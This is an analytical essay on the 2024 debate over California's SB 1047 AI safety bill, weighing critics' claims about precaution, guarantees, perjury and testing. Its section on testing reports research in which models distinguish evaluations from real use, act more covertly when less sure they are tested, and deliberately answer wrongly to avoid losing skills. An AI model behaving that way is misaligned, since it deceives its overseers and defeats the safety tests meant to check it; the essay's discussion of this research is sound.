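Ball wrote that models without a determination could "sort of" exist, but under the thumb of the state and after a regulatory process that he guessed might last months or years. That made the second route sound more like licensing than it was, because the February text let developers put the safeguards in place themselves, without anyone's approval. But for the models it covered, the February bill did much of what Ball accused it of. Its duties came before training, and a developer had to hold off if an unreasonable risk remained. A company that could not resolve its doubts about the safeguards could not lawfully train by either route.

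"All AI development" was an exaggeration, and Ball thought GPT-4 might fall below the bill's main threshold. He said "all" because of the clauses on models of similar performance. He argued that small open-source models were matching older, much larger ones almost every week, so a performance test would soon cover startups as well as the big companies, which he thought were the most likely to capture their regulator. He also found the clause on "similar general capability" so vague that it might cover every general-purpose model. In June the Assembly deleted the performance clauses, which removed his grounds for saying "all".

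### Guilty until proven innocent

Adam Thierer of R Street had been making the general case against precaution for years, and he brought it to Congress while the California bill was in the Senate. On 21 March, in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2024) urged a House subcommittee to give AI entrepreneurs a green light and not treat new services as "guilty until proven innocent". He applied the phrase to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which was the subject of the hearing. He also asked Congress to preempt state and local AI laws.

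The phrase doesn't fit the executive order well. The order required companies training the largest models to report their plans and safety test results to the government, but did not require them to prove a model safe before going ahead. Thierer had earlier used the same words to criticize the Biden White House's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He seems to have meant almost any regulation that comes before harm, a much broader category than laws that reverse the burden of proof.

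He turned to California in an R Street commentary of 2 May, warning that state bills threatened to derail the AI revolution. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quoted his complaint that SB 1047 would give the Frontier Model Division "sweeping powers". It also quoted his preference for rules that treat algorithmic innovations as innocent until proven guilty and rely on "actual evidence of harm". R Street republished part of the article under the heading *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress*, so by then the institute was also applying the principle's name to the California bill.

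The *Reason* article, however, was mainly about Hawaii, where a bill would have committed the government to the precautionary principle by name, shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wanted to innovate, and required "affirmative proof of safety" from AI developers. It would also have created an office to decide whether and when companies could offer new AI tools to consumers. This is strong precaution in the Wingspread sense, with a licensing office added. California's bill had no such declaration or office, and even its strictest draft let developers certify their own models. The Hawaii bill supports the critics' claim that some legislators wanted strong precaution for AI, but it went much further than Wiener's bill.

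The article also reported that, under the bill, developers could face criminal penalties if someone used their models for nefarious purposes. SB 1047 exposed developers to criminal penalties through perjury, for false statements in their own certificates. A crime by someone else did not make the developer criminally liable, although it might prompt prosecutors to look again at what the developer had certified.

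Other think tanks added arguments that spring, not all of them about precaution. In May, the Abundance Institute published *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), which argued that extreme rhetoric about extinction leads policymakers to adopt stringent rules that could chill or cancel useful innovation. Its examples included an article by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom Ball would later call the intellectual force behind SB 1047. The paper also acknowledged that algorithmic systems can pose real threats. The paper's argument may explain why a legislature would choose precaution, but it is not evidence that California's did, since legislators who fear AI can still write a modest law.

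Shortly after the Senate passed the bill, the Foundation for American Innovation, another free-market group, based its argument in *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* on how easily models can be misused. It gave the example of computer vision, an ordinary ability that could conceivably make a model "hazardous" in the wrong hands. The foundation granted that dangerous capabilities might be coming and that some restrictions on releasing them could be justified, but it objected that the bill was too vague and held the wrong people legally responsible.

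In an early June *Forbes* column, the economist James Broughel was more willing than the others to defend precaution in principle. He described it as banning potentially harmful technologies until someone shows they are safe, and thought it could suit clear and imminent existential threats, such as those from enriched uranium. He argued that threats from AI were not obviously imminent and that its likely benefits were too great to withhold.

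Most of the column argues instead that SB 1047 would achieve little. Broughel agreed with Ball and ITIF that problems with advanced AI are hard to predict, but while they thought developers could not honestly make the required assessments, he thought developers could make them and still miss the danger. He also wrote that the bill did almost nothing about deliberate misuse, because terrorists and rogue states would ignore it, while other critics were complaining that it held developers responsible for misuse. Both complaints can be true of a law that burdens developers heavily without making anyone much safer. Broughel was working from an old draft, though, and still described the positive safety determination, which the Senate had replaced in April.

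### The June letter

The think tanks made the charge in a joint letter to Wiener and the legislature. Thierer dates the letter to 18 June 2024 in a running list of his work on AI. R Street published it as *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, and the copy from the International Center for Law & Economics lists ten signatories. Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley signed for the Abundance Institute and Thierer for R Street. The others included officers of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the American Consumer Institute, the Center for Data Innovation and ALEC Action, but nobody signed for Cato or Mercatus.

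The signatories' first objection was that the bill "codified" the precautionary principle as the limited duty exemption, which would make developers guarantee, before training even began, that nobody could misuse their models for various harmful purposes. They called this standard unreasonable and impractical because AI is general-purpose, and wrote that it could expose developers to criminal and civil liability for actions beyond their control. In February, Ball had also used the word "codified" to describe the positive safety determination.

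This misdescribed the June bill in two ways. The limited duty exemption had been optional since April, so it required nothing of developers that did not seek it. It also did not involve a guarantee. The signatories mention the $100 million threshold, which first appeared in the Assembly's print of 5 June, and the same print defined reasonable assurance as something less than "full certainty or practical certainty". Their complaint would have been better founded had they argued that serious doubt about the safeguards would stop a project with or without the exemption.

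The letter's remaining objections concerned cost, scope and open source. The signatories warned that compliance costs and fees could drive businesses out of California. They also thought the definition of a covered model was arbitrary because computing prices fall. A company that trained a model above the threshold would be regulated forever, while a competitor that trained a similar model for less six months later might not be. This is a good point about the threshold, but it does not fit easily with the letter's first objection. A legislature applying the precautionary principle strictly would have covered the cheaper model too, since it would be just as dangerous.

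The objection about open source follows more directly from the argument about precaution. The signatories argued that precaution combined with liability was incompatible with how people have written and shared open-source software for decades, and that the bill would gradually phase out open models near the frontier. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer as it could if it ran the model on its own servers, so before release it has to consider everything that anyone might later do with them.

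The signatories asked for substantial changes to the bill or its withdrawal. The Assembly deleted the limited duty exemption, the clause in which the think tanks had located the precautionary principle, after a committee hearing held on the date of the letter. This was hardly the change they wanted, because the exemption had been a developer's only way out of the bill's main duties.

### Who was speaking for whom

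The think tanks were less united, and in two cases less involved, than a list of their names suggests.

| Institution | Institutional positions on SB 1047 | Personal writing by its scholars | Use of the framework's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street | Commentary, 2 May; June letter; veto letter, 27 August; commentary after the veto, 30 September | Thierer's Medium essay on where the bill fits historically, 26 August | Precaution by name in June, absent from the August letter |
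| Abundance Institute | June letter | Chilson's newsletter, August | Precaution by name in June; a presumption of guilt in August |
| Mercatus | Signed neither letter | Ball's newsletter, though he was at Hoover when he wrote the February post | Precaution in February; permissionless innovation and the burden of proof in August |
| Cato | Signed neither letter | No writing on the bill in the framework's terms | None |

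Ball is the main link between Mercatus and the bill. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) introduced him as a Mercatus research fellow in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, an October podcast for the legal site Lawfare. He had also criticized the bill as a Mercatus fellow in an *Orange County Register* op-ed, which the trade group Chamber of Progress quoted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. But his two best-known pieces on the bill appeared in his personal newsletter, so they are evidence of his opinions, not the center's.

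Not all of Ball's writing against the bill concerned precaution. *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 17 June 2024) argued that any regulation of AI models themselves belongs at the federal level. Someone who thinks developers should prove their models safe could agree with that, provided the requirement were federal.

Cato's connection is looser still. It has long favored permissionless innovation, and Thierer once directed its telecommunications studies, but it does not appear to have been a party to this argument about SB 1047. The only Cato item for 2024 in Thierer's list is an event about AI policy on 5 December, more than two months after the veto.

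### The August letter

By 27 August, when the bill was close to passing, the opponents had turned to the governor. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) lists eight signatories, of which only R Street had also signed in June. Most of the others were business and technology groups, including the Bay Area Council, the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. TechFreedom, a think tank, also signed, but the Abundance Institute did not.

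The signatories acknowledged that Wiener and his allies had accepted several amendments in good faith, but argued that these could not fix what they now called the bill's fundamental problem, that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted legislation that held bad actors directly responsible. They called the harms entirely theoretical and objected that a state agency could redefine which models the bill covered. They did not use the word "precaution", and they no longer complained about a guarantee before training.

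The complaint that the bill regulated development is different from the complaint that it required proof of safety, because a legislature can do the first without the second, as the seat belt rule does. By September, the complaint about development was also the fairer one. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which took no side, described the bill that month as looking "principally to the development process", with measures before training and before deployment, and contrasted it with other state efforts against misinformation, abuse and discrimination.

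The signatories' description of the new standard kept some of the old argument. They wrote that developers would have to provide "reasonable care" that their models won't create harm, a phrase that makes sense only if "care" is read as "assurance" or "guarantee." They also quoted eight members of California's congressional delegation, who thought it difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes. Under the August amendments, however, developers would certify their compliance with the bill, and they would also have to assess the risk that their own protocol might prove inadequate. Ball complained that open-model developers would in effect have to confess every year that their models were less secure. A requirement to state such doubts every year is hard to reconcile with a requirement to guarantee safety.

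The two letters came from different groups, and a coalition made up largely of trade groups had less reason than Thierer and Chilson to care about the philosophy of burdens of proof. But the change went beyond the signatories. When *Reason* returned to the bill that month in *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, it relied on Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur who thought it a fundamental mistake to regulate AI technology instead of its applications. The article did not mention the precautionary principle, which had been the theme of the magazine's earlier article.

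### Whether the charge survived the amendments

Several critics thought that the amendments had made little difference. The Dispatch counted ten major revisions but concluded that the core of the bill was the same, since the most advanced models still faced assessments, testing, shutdown requirements, certification and incident reports. *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA's SB1047*, published after the veto by the Pelican Institute, a free-market think tank in Louisiana, still described the bill as requiring developers to guarantee their safeguards. The Dispatch was right that most of the duties had survived. Pelican's description was even less accurate for the enrolled text than for the June version, because the standard had by then become reasonable care.

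Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who headed AI policy at the Abundance Institute and had held a senior post at the Federal Trade Commission, took the amendments more seriously. In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, published in his personal newsletter, Out of Control, shortly before the final votes, he noted that the amendments had removed the Frontier Model Division, its power to set requirements before release, the performance clause, the criminal penalties and the fees. He called the bill "clearly much less authoritarian than it was" but concluded that it looked like an industry-wide consent order that presumed the industry was already guilty.

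A consent order is a settlement in which a company accused of breaking the law agrees to conditions, typically for twenty years in FTC cases. Chilson noticed that SB 1047 contained the usual conditions, such as documented processes, audits, incident reports and disclosure. The FTC, however, imposes them on one company after an alleged violation, whereas California would impose them on every developer above the threshold before any violation was alleged. Taken literally, this argument would also count against food hygiene rules and building codes, which apply to people who have done nothing wrong, and few builders see the building code as an accusation.

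Chilson's account of enforcement is stronger. He argued that an ordinary plaintiff has to present a plausible case before seeing the defendant's documents, while the Attorney General would already hold much of the developer's paperwork and could search it after an accident. A large accident would look like proof of carelessness, and because most companies settle, a court might never decide whether the state had met its burden of proof. In his hypothetical, a covered model misses a bug in a security update. The update disables millions of computers, causes $400 million of damage and leaves one woman with severe kidney damage when her dialysis machine fails. The prosecutor in his example argues that $400 million is close enough to the bill's $500 million threshold to count as a critical harm.

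Under the enrolled text, the percentage fine required a violation that caused bodily harm or property damage, so the prosecutor in Chilson's invented example could have relied on the woman's injury without arguing about the total. The state would still have had to prove that the developer broke one of its duties and that the breach caused the injury. Chilson's real example, the FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook over Cambridge Analytica, fits the text less well. By his account nobody was injured, and the FTC won by alleging procedural missteps under an earlier consent order. California's Attorney General could not have collected the percentage fine for such missteps without harm or an imminent threat.

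The early drafts required developers to certify their determination to the Frontier Model Division, and Chilson also thought an official hostile to AI could have read this as requiring the division to accept the certificate before training began. The August text only required developers to "transmit" their protocols. He admitted that this undercut such a reading, but he feared that an aggressive agency could still coax the few companies involved into waiting for approval. His worry about informal pressure is reasonable, but he was also conceding that the law itself no longer came close to requiring permission.

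Thierer's commentary on the veto, *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, appeared on R Street's site on 30 September. He wrote that the bill treated creating powerful computational systems as inherently risky, and that policymakers should instead look at results and address "provable risks" in specific uses. The Assembly committee had described the bill similarly in June, when it proposed to end the exemption, and in this respect the amendments had strengthened the presumption against large models. But the presumption now had milder consequences, because the standard had become reasonable care.

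Thierer thought it better for agencies to regulate AI within their own fields, as the aviation and highway safety regulators and the FDA do, though he allowed that some of them might be too aggressive. But the FDA makes companies prove a drug is safe before they sell it, a far heavier burden than anything in the enrolled SB 1047. Someone who prefers that approach is objecting mainly to a general AI rule, and less to the burden of proof.

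In his second post, *SB 1047 is Amended*, on Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that his main criticisms had not changed since February: the new agency would be open to political pressure, the bill required safety standards that did not exist, and its liability rules threatened open-source AI. He did not list precaution. He now argued that "more-or-less permissionless innovation" had helped software to flourish, and that anyone who wanted to depart from it should meet a high burden of proof that the cost was necessary. He did not think the bill's backers had met it.

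In February, Ball objected to the burden that the bill would place on developers. The amendments greatly reduced that burden, but by August he was writing about what legislators must show before they pass any bill. He accepted that if AI were already dangerous enough to make untested releases wildly irresponsible, something like the amended SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways" to deal with it. He did not believe that AI was already that dangerous, and he thought that public policy should react to known facts. Further amendments to the bill's duties could not have answered that objection, because it would apply to any law against a danger that had not yet appeared.

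## Could any developer have met the standard?

The critics' strongest practical objection to SB 1047 was that no developer could comply with it. The objection is sound if the bill required developers to prove that a model would never help anyone do something terrible. No amount of testing can prove that, because failed attempts to misuse a model don't rule out a later success. Requiring such proof before a developer could train a large model would have banned large models, whatever the bill's sponsors intended.

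### Guarantees, assurances and care

The think tanks' June letter used the word "guarantee". In law, whoever gives a guarantee is answerable if the promised outcome fails, however careful they were. *The California Approach*, from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank in Austin, used stronger words. It lists an "assurance that there is zero possibility" of hazardous capabilities among the faults of laws like SB 1047. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2025) repeated the sentence in a document dated May, more than seven months after the veto.

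The Texas wording matches the February draft's "reasonably exclude the possibility" except that it omits "reasonably", and without that word the phrase does mean zero possibility. The bill never defined the full phrase. Foley & Lardner's client note *California Proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* paraphrased it as a "reasonable belief" that the model had no such capability. That reading is generous, because someone who is 90 percent sure that a model is harmless has a reasonable belief but has hardly excluded the possibility that it isn't.

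SB 1047 used "reasonable assurance" as the standard for the safety and security protocol from the start, and for the exemption from June. Auditors use the same phrase. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are free of serious error claims a high degree of confidence, short of certainty. The California Legislature wrote much the same limit into the 5 June text, but reasonable assurance is still a claim about the facts.

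"Reasonable care" is a standard for conduct. The usual illustration is a 1947 proposal by Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, that omitting a precaution is negligent when its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss (B < P × L). If a precaution would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $500 million disaster, it prevents an expected loss of $50,000, and a developer that refused to spend $10,000 on it would be negligent. California juries hear vaguer instructions, but the weighing is similar.

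Critics used much the same language even as the standard changed. A coalition's request for a veto, published in September by the trade association CCIA (2024), still warned of liability for "failing to guarantee against harmful uses" by third parties, although the enrolled bill's standard had been reasonable care for weeks. The most systematic reply, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), appeared the same month. It collected claims that developers would have to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" the safety of "every possible use". It agreed with a group of opposing researchers at Caltech that this would be "virtually impossible", but pointed out that when their letter appeared the bill already said it did not require full or practical certainty.

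Brookings was right about the wording. It also suggested that the misreading had helped push reasonable assurance out of the bill, and predicted that the change would bring less rigor about safety but more legal certainty, since courts have centuries of precedent on reasonable care. The prediction is plausible, but Brookings offered no direct evidence about why the standard changed, and the bill's supporters gave a different reason, that models can behave in ways nobody foresees. Brookings was wrong that after August the Attorney General could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. In the enrolled text, a milder form of that condition limited only the percentage fine.

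So "guarantee" was the wrong word for every version of the bill, but the February standard could still have been impossible to meet.

### The wastewater plant

Ball's best illustration was a phishing email. In his February post on Hyperdimensional, he imagined a hacker who tells a language model, in broken English, that he is the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and needs all the employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polished message. The hacker adds a malicious link, fakes the director's address and sends it. Ball had GPT-4 write such an email, and asked how a developer could rule out such an attack when so much depends on the plant's own security.

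Suppose the model is large enough for the bill to cover, and the hacker reaches the plant's controls and does more than $500 million of damage. Few attacks on a single plant would do that much damage, so this assumption already favors Ball. The February text then works as follows.

1. The plant probably counts as critical infrastructure, which the California Legislature defined to include systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on public health. The harm is therefore on the bill's list.
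2. The model's skill at writing the email is a hazardous capability only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This is the test of marginal risk, and the example fails it. The link and the faked address, which take some technical skill, are the hacker's own work. He could get the prose from a bilingual friend, a translation program or a smaller model.
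3. The developer could therefore make the positive safety determination while knowing perfectly well that its model writes phishing emails.
4. A determination was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests and so reached an inaccurate result. Everybody in the field knew about phishing, so the developer would have had to consider it. Having done so and reached an accurate result, it would not be in breach.

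Ball's own demonstration supports the second step. He thought GPT-4 might fall below the bill's main threshold, and if it did, the email was written by a model the bill did not cover.

The standard looks harder to meet for a developer that did not make the determination and wanted to publish its weights. The February text required such a developer, before release, to use reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from creating a "derivative model that was used to cause a critical harm". Derivative models included unmodified copies. Unlike the clause next to it, this one did not mention hazardous capabilities. The term "critical harm" referred back to the list of harms, but the text did not specify whether the marginal-risk test also applied. Under a literal reading, a hacker who downloads the weights and uses his own copy to write the email has done what the developer was supposed to prevent. A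 court might have read the marginal-risk test into the clause, or found that no reasonable safeguard was available. But Ball quoted this clause when he wrote that the rules made open release impossible, and its drafting gave his claim some support.

The example is weaker under the enrolled text, which now covered a cyberattack on infrastructure only if the model conducted it or provided "precise instructions" for conducting it. A request to reset a password is neither an attack nor precise instructions for one. A prosecutor could try the residual category of other grave harms of comparable severity, but would then have to show that the model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The bill didn't define "materially", but it is hard to call a contribution material if the hacker could have replaced it in ten minutes.

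The bill also excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people overstated this exclusion, since information can be public and still be beyond the reach of an "ordinary person". That is correct, and it would matter for technical material that specialists can find in journals, but much less for phishing, because anyone with a search engine can find sample messages. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a new email tailored to one plant, since the email itself was never public, even if the method for writing it was.

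Even if the state got past all of this, it would still have to prove a lack of reasonable care, and Hand's formula suggests why it would probably lose. Only a model that refused to write password notices, or checked who was asking, would have stopped this hacker. Refusal would inconvenience every honest IT department and barely reduce the risk, because the hacker would go elsewhere. So the developer would not be in breach under the final text either, if it had written its protocol and assessed the model before release.

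The developer's legal position was probably worst in the summer, between those two versions. The June rewrite had removed the marginal-risk test, and the bill did not yet include the word "materially". A letter to Wiener from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), dated 2 August, quotes the bill as covering harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable". An email enables an attack in the loose sense that the attack used it, so the developer would have had to rely on the public-information exclusion and on the word "unreasonable". Few critics, if any, seem to have noticed that the bill had become stricter on this point since February.

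A model that could find an unknown flaw in the plant's control software and write the code to exploit it would give the hacker something he could not easily get otherwise. Under the February text that would be a hazardous capability, and under the final text it could well amount to conducting the attack or giving precise instructions for it. Ball's example is weaker than his broader question of how a developer could know in advance whether its model would be able to do that.

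### Which drafts needed a forecast?

ITIF's February commentary objected that developers would have to predict a model's performance before training it. According to the commentary, a developer could either make that prediction and certify the model or submit to a "formidable nine-step regulatory regime" that would be "entirely impractical".

The first option was easier for some developers than ITIF implied. Under the February version of the bill, a developer whose model was weaker than one already known to be safe could qualify by forecasting only its benchmark scores, which even Ball thought developers could do. Only developers near the frontier had to forecast specific abilities to qualify.

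A developer that could not make the determination had to follow the nine steps, which also required a prediction, this time about whether the planned precautions would work.

A company can write a safety plan without knowing what its model will be able to do. It might commit to testing the model at intervals during training, stopping if the model reaches a specified level of capability, and keeping the weights secure until the results are in. It would need grounds for thinking that these precautions would hold across the range of things the model might turn out to do. That is still hard to judge if the model could be stolen halfway through training or misbehave before anyone has tested it.

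| Version | What the developer had to do before training | Did it need a forecast of capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| February | Decide whether it could make the determination; if not, write a protocol giving reasonable assurance | Yes, to make the determination; otherwise a forecast that the safeguards would hold |
| April to early June | The same, but it could skip the question of an exemption | Only if it wanted the exemption |
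| After the June rewrite | Write a protocol giving reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | No, but it still had to predict how much risk the safeguards would leave |
| Enrolled text | Write a protocol whose protections would amount to reasonable care, with a testing procedure | No; the assessment of the model itself came after training, before use or release |

ITIF's objection was therefore accurate for a frontier developer that wanted the determination, and overstated for everyone else. By September, most of what it objected to was no longer in the bill, but critics kept making the objection. Jess Miers, a law professor who had worked for the Chamber of Progress, wrote in Techdirt's *SB 1047*, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, that developers must first decide whether they can make a "positive safety determination". The Legislature had deleted that term five months earlier.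 Her article also attacks the reasonable care standard as too vague to protect a developer from endless litigation. Only this second complaint applies to the text she was asking Newsom to veto.

### Jail for being wrong

Critics made the impossibility argument alarming by combining it with perjury. They argued that if a developer must swear to something it cannot know, and swearing falsely is a felony, then honest engineers risk prison. Ball wrote in February that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony", even if they had nothing to do with the harm. ITIF thought that the new state office could "seemingly" hold developers liable for a felony if other people used their models in unpredictable ways. Brookings reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

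Brookings answered that California prosecutors must prove a defendant willfully stated that information was true while knowing it was false, so an incorrect prediction isn't perjury. Wiener had told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz the same thing, adding that harms resulting from a model are not perjury either. Brookings noted that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove. It acknowledged that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the provision, and it treated whether criminal liability was appropriate as a separate question.

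This refutes Ball's version and ITIF's, because nothing a stranger later does with the model can make an honest certificate false.

Andreessen Horowitz had a better argument. In its August letter, the firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but objected to what officers would have to swear to. The certificate had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms that a model might reasonably cause, and the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient. There is no agreed method for making these estimates. An officer would have to choose which remote dangers to mention and how to describe them, and would worry that after a disaster a prosecutor would think an omission was deliberate. The firm predicted that lawyers would advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless to their readers. It cited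 a study of financial disclosure in which analysts made worse decisions as disclosure increased beyond a certain volume.

Section 125 of the California Penal Code helps the firm's case, although its letter did not use it. The section treats an unqualified statement of what a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement that the person knows to be false. An executive who swore without qualification that a model had no hazardous capability, with no idea whether that was so, could not have defended himself by saying he hadn't known it was untrue. But a sincere belief is still a defense, and the section covers only unqualified statements. The February certificate had to specify the basis for the developer's conclusion, so an executive could have qualified his statement by writing down what the company had tested, what it had found and how confident it was. The perjury penalty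 would then have applied to executives who claimed knowledge they didn't have, which is roughly what a legislature would want.

Andreessen Horowitz was probably right that cautious officers would have over-disclosed. That would have meant more paperwork and less clarity, which is much less serious than a felony for being wrong. The August amendments removed the perjury clause and left, according to Brookings, the ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings doubted that the change would matter much because perjury convictions are so rare. Officers would still have tended to list everything, since the enrolled text still required an annual statement of the same risks.

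### What a test can rule out

All versions of the bill relied on testing, so the stronger form of the impossibility claim is that even if the bill asked only for reasonable confidence, existing tests could not provide it. Miers argued that developers would struggle to rule out unforeseen hazards with any confidence because so much about AI models is a "black box". Andreessen Horowitz complained that developers and auditors had no standardized safety metrics to apply. Brookings, on the other side of the debate, agreed that it is hard to bring out the full capabilities of a large language model and that the best methods for doing so were still developing.

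Testing is better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't. If a model fails to guide a tester through a dangerous procedure, it may only have failed for that team, with those prompts and that much effort. Even if it fails in all of *n* independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. After 300 trials without a success, the rate could still be 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 successes in a million attempts by users. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use.

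Testers get around this by looking for a weaker ability that the dangerous one depends on. If a model cannot answer textbook virology questions even after experts have fine-tuned it to do so, it isn't going to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The February bill took this approach, with a safety margin and a requirement that tests allow for fine-tuning by outside experts. It also had a problem that critics could have emphasized more. Even a developer on the nine-step route had to name, before training, specific tests and results that would be "sufficient to reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. If no such tests existed, the developer could use neither route. A developer could probably have named some, since total failure at the easy steps would be sufficient, as in the virology example, but a strong model would not fail those steps.

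When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that, unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule out that this one would significantly help someone trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous either, so it released the model with stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. In July, OpenAI similarly chose to treat its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

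The companies were applying their own thresholds, which differ from the bill's, but the parallel is close enough to be informative. Under the February text, Anthropic could very likely have made the determination for its older models but not for Opus 4, where it would have had to rely on safeguards, as it in fact chose to do. Ball and ITIF were right that a frontier developer would be unable to make the determination, but wrong to largely dismiss the option of relying on safeguards, since two of the leading companies later did something similar voluntarily and kept releasing products.

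Research published since the veto has also undermined confidence in clean results. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline 0.92. This doesn't show that models act on the difference, but Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found some evidence that they do in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions against its instructions, and the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But when they altered the model's written reasoning to make it less inclined to think it was being tested,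 covert actions went up, which means some of the improvement depended on the model thinking it was in a test.

That work concerns how models choose to behave. A test of dangerous capability fails differently, when a model performs worse than it can. The evidence that models do this deliberately is thinner and comes mostly from contrived settings. Apollo Research reported in December 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that high scores would lead its developers to remove its skills. Fine-tuning a model on the task is a partial remedy because it tends to bring out abilities the model has held back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go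 undetected.

These findings support the critics' case against the February draft. Its "reasonably exclude" standard was one that only weak models could meet, and it has become harder to meet as models have improved. The findings do much less to support the case against the enrolled text, which required a developer to run a sensible testing procedure, record it and take care over safeguards. A company can do all that with imperfect tests, provided that it doesn't treat a clean result as proof of safety. If anything, unreliable tests strengthen the supporters' argument for safeguards that don't depend on test results. But they would also have made the law's ban on release harder to enforce, because the Attorney General would have had to use the same tests to show an unreasonable risk.

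The impossibility argument is strongest for open-weight models, even against the final text. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on a website that argued for the bill, promised that a developer could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. The developer of a model like Opus 4 could not make that determination, but it could fall back on safeguards because it ran the model on its own servers. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Most open-source developers had models too small for the bill to cover, so the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was wrong about them when it told Newsom that open-source developers might find compliance "perhaps impossible". But for a developer whose tests could not rule out a mass-casualty capability,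 and whose safeguards would not survive publication, reasonable care might well have meant keeping the weights private.

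## Why did supporters call the bill light-touch?

On 20 May 2024, the day before the Senate passed SB 1047, Scott Wiener answered his critics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that he had made the bill as light-touch as possible and had rejected three stricter ideas that major voices in AI had promoted: automatic liability, which makes a developer pay for the damage its model causes however careful it was; a requirement to get a state license before release; and a right for members of the public to sue under the bill. Only the Attorney General could sue, and Wiener expected the office to do so rarely because its resources are limited.

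No version of the bill contained any of the three, although in June an Assembly committee proposed a private auditor's certificate before release, which came close to a license. Leaving out a new right to sue mattered less than it seems to because, as Wiener pointed out, anyone injured by a model can already sue its developer under ordinary California law, and the bill did not change that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the final bill even relied on such suits, since published protocols and audits would help victims show that a developer had been careless.

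In other respects, Wiener described the bill as less strict than its text. He wrote that a developer whose tests revealed a catastrophic risk would have to take reasonable steps to reduce it, but the April text also required a developer without an exemption to have a protocol in place before training that gave reasonable assurance. He wrote that the requirements applied only to models costing over $100 million, but the text contained no cost threshold until June. By September, amendments had made both descriptions roughly true.

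In July, Wiener insisted that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred, according to Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. No version of the bill limited suits in that way, and Wiener himself had mentioned suits over an imminent threat in his May letter.

### Light compared with what?

Newspapers picked up the phrase from a letter sent on 7 August to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "remarkably light-touch" relative to the scale of the risks. They noted that it had no licensing regime, did not require an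 agency's permission to train or deploy a model, relied on companies' own assessments of risk, and did not hold companies strictly liable if a catastrophe happened.

The four's case for calling the bill light-touch depends largely on comparing it with the risks. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely could agree with everything they wrote about the text and still find it burdensome. They were also describing the stricter bill from before the August amendments, which, TIME reported, still required developers to provide reasonable assurances. Bengio (2024) again called the bill light-touch in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* on 15 August, the day Wiener announced those amendments.

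Hinton had also praised the bill as strong, saying in a press release from Wiener's office that it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth". A law can require little and still be firmly enforced, so this is compatible with calling the bill light-touch, but the two descriptions were aimed at different audiences.

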